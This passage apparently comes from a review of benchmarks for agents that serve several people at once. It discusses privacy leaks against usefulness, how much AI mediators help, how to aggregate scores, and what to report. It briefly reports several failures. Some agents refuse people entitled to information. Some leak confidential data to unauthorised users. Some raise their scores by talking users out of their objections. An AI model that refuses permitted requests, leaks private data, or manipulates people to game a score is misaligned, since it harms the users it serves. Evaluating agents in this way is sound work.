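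| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.4 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 95.9 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.5 | 98.6 | 60.3 |

GLM-5.3 has the best meeting result, though a fifth of its meetings failed. Its standard error is 2.7 points and Gemini-3.5-Flash's is 3.0. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for their difference is about −1 to 15 points. Both agents were tested on the same meetings, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise.

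A privacy score means little without a usefulness score. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaks, but it fails to help about 40% of the people who have a right to the information. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, meeting success rose by 15 points while usefulness stayed at about 60. Claude Sonnet 5 leaks much less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it also refuses more people it should help. The trade-off isn't fixed, since GLM-5.3 scores above 90 on both privacy and usefulness.

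The privacy score is an average over unauthorised users, which can make leaks seem rarer than they are. By the last reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.8 for privacy but had disclosed something to an unauthorised person in 36.3% of episodes. The share of episodes with a leak is more useful to a company deciding whether to give an agent its salary file.

The best agent in GroupTravelBench may have benefited from sharing a model family with the simulated travellers, since both come from DeepSeek. DeepSeek models also play the office staff in Muses-Bench, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro came sixth there at scheduling meetings, with 67.1%. A shared family therefore doesn't guarantee first place, although it could still help.

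Readers should check which part of a benchmark a score covers. *Org-Agent* (September 2026), a paper on agents for organisations, uses only the 108 partial-disclosure meetings from Muses-Bench. GLM-5.3 scores 75.0 on that half, so comparing another agent's result there with GLM-5.3's published 80.1 would be unfair to the other agent.

The strongest models available in early December 2026 are newer than any in the GroupTravelBench, Muses-Bench, ProMediate or SoCRATES tables. Scores rose quickly from one model to the next, so none of these figures establishes a limit on what agents can do.

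### How much the mediators added

Liu and colleagues first posted ProMediate in October 2025. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 played the mediator and Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties. Their headline result is that, with competing parties, the social mediator raised agreement by 3.6 percentage points more than the generic one. Subtracting the rise that occurred without any mediator shows how much each mediator added.

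| Parties | Difficulty | Added by generic mediator | Added by social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | Easy | +1.4 | +3.9 |
| Avoiding | Easy | −3.2 | −4.2 |
| No assigned style | Medium | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Competing | Hard | +0.2 | +3.8 |

The social mediator helped in two conditions, made no difference in one and made things worse in another. It gave no benefit on average across the two kinds of easy group. When Liu and colleagues compare the easy and hard settings, their figure for the easy one covers only the accommodating groups.

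A second experiment compared three models as social mediators on a single scenario. Agreement rose by 9.3 points with o4-mini, 9.0 with GPT-4.1 and 4.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 is too small to rank them from one scenario. GPT-4.1 also received the highest grade for the quality of its interventions, 4.84 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for o4-mini and 3.79 for Claude Sonnet 4. However, GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so the grades may be biased towards its own style.

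In SoCRATES, published in June 2026, Yun and colleagues found that the best of eight mediators, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the remaining gap to full agreement. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite closed 33.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 31.9%. Each mediator had one run per scenario and condition, so the order of these three is uncertain.

The two proprietary mediators are small, cheap versions, although the paper describes its agents as frontier models. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro were candidates for playing the parties but never served as mediators. "About a third" is therefore the best result among the mediators tested, and a stronger model might well have closed more.

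The average also covers very different disputes. Mediators closed 41.3% of the gap in commercial transactions and 16.6% in conflicts within organisations. A single mediator's results in each field are less reliable because each field has only five underlying disputes. Qwen3-30B, the weakest mediator overall, had the highest healthcare score of any mediator (48.6) but a negative score in commercial transactions (−7.9), meaning the parties ended up further apart than without it.

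Readers can't compare the two benchmarks' numbers directly, because only SoCRATES divides the gain by the remaining gap. A gain of 3.8 points would close 7.6% of the gap if the parties would reach an agreement level of 0.50 on their own, but 38% if they would reach 0.90.

### One number or several

People choosing an agent want a single figure, and there are good reasons to give them one. For example, if a benchmark publishes ten scores, choosing the main figure in advance prevents each developer from advertising whichever score its agent does best on.

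An average is the easiest overall score to compute, but its weights are often accidental. The overall Muses-Bench score averages five columns: two for conflicting instructions, two for confidential information and one for meetings. Meetings therefore count half as much as either of the other scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Gemini-3.5-Flash on this average, 83.0 to 82.7. If the three scenarios counted equally, Gemini-3.5-Flash would score higher, 81.1 to 80.6.

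*μ-Bench* counts a session as a success only if the agent handles every participant's request correctly, protects all private information and leaves any records in the right state. This has an advantage over an average, in which helping one person can make up for failing another. The best of the proprietary voice agents succeeded in 62.2% of sessions without tools and 65.4% of those with tools, while no open-weight agent reached 20%.

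A failure can have many causes, so Lin, Chen and colleagues also report whether the agent knew who was speaking to whom, kept track of each person's requests, and respected permissions while treating people evenly. Open-weight agents mostly kept within their permissions but lost track of who wanted what. The researchers then gave one of these agents, MiniCPM-o 4.5, a version of the conversation without overlapping speech and with each speaker identified. Its success rate rose from 19.4% to 31.4%, so difficulty hearing people properly explained only some of its failures.

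A strict rule would currently make a poor headline score for group travel. No agent scores above 12% even when a valid plan is the only requirement. Adding further conditions would push most agents towards zero, where the score no longer distinguishes a nearly good plan from a hopeless one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that none of their metrics alone captures a mediator's abilities. In a statistical analysis of how the metrics vary together, the rise in agreement and the efficiency on each topic largely measured the same thing, while the quality grade for interventions fit neither of the two groups that emerged. Such an analysis is useful for deciding what to publish, since a score needs its own column only if it varies independently of the others.

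For tasks with clear right answers, such as scheduling meetings or managing file access, the best main result to report is a strict success rate, followed by the separate scores. For tasks with graded outcomes, such as planning trips, publishing a small, fixed set of scores without an overall average is safer.

### A reporting checklist

| Report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact agent version, reasoning setting and test date | GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning isn't a fair measure of GPT-5.1 with it |
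| Benchmark version and which tasks were used | GLM-5.3 scores 80.1 on all Muses-Bench meetings and 75.0 on half of them |
| Outcome scores on both original and effective preferences, with each user's concession loss | An agent can raise its score by talking people out of their objections |
| The worst-off user's score, in points and as a share of what that person could have had | An average or a ratio can hide one person's bad holiday |
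| Results for each group size, with trip length and number of cities | Larger groups in GroupTravelBench also take longer trips |
| Exact versions and instructions of the simulated users and the judge, and results with a second model in each role | Either can favour agents from its own family |
| The number of failed runs, their causes, and averages with and without them | Qwen3.5-Plus produced no plan in 27% of runs |
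| Confidence intervals based on resampling tasks, paired when comparing agents | Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how much the choice of tasks matters |

For the best agent in GroupTravelBench, a compact report might read: "DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning (May 2026) averaged 10.47 points per traveller on effective preferences, over three runs of 650 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the travellers. The agent produced a plan in 99.7% of runs and a valid plan in 8%." A complete report would also need the score on original preferences, the lowest-scoring traveller's points and an interval that reflects the choice of tasks. Cheng and colleagues could calculate all three from saved runs.
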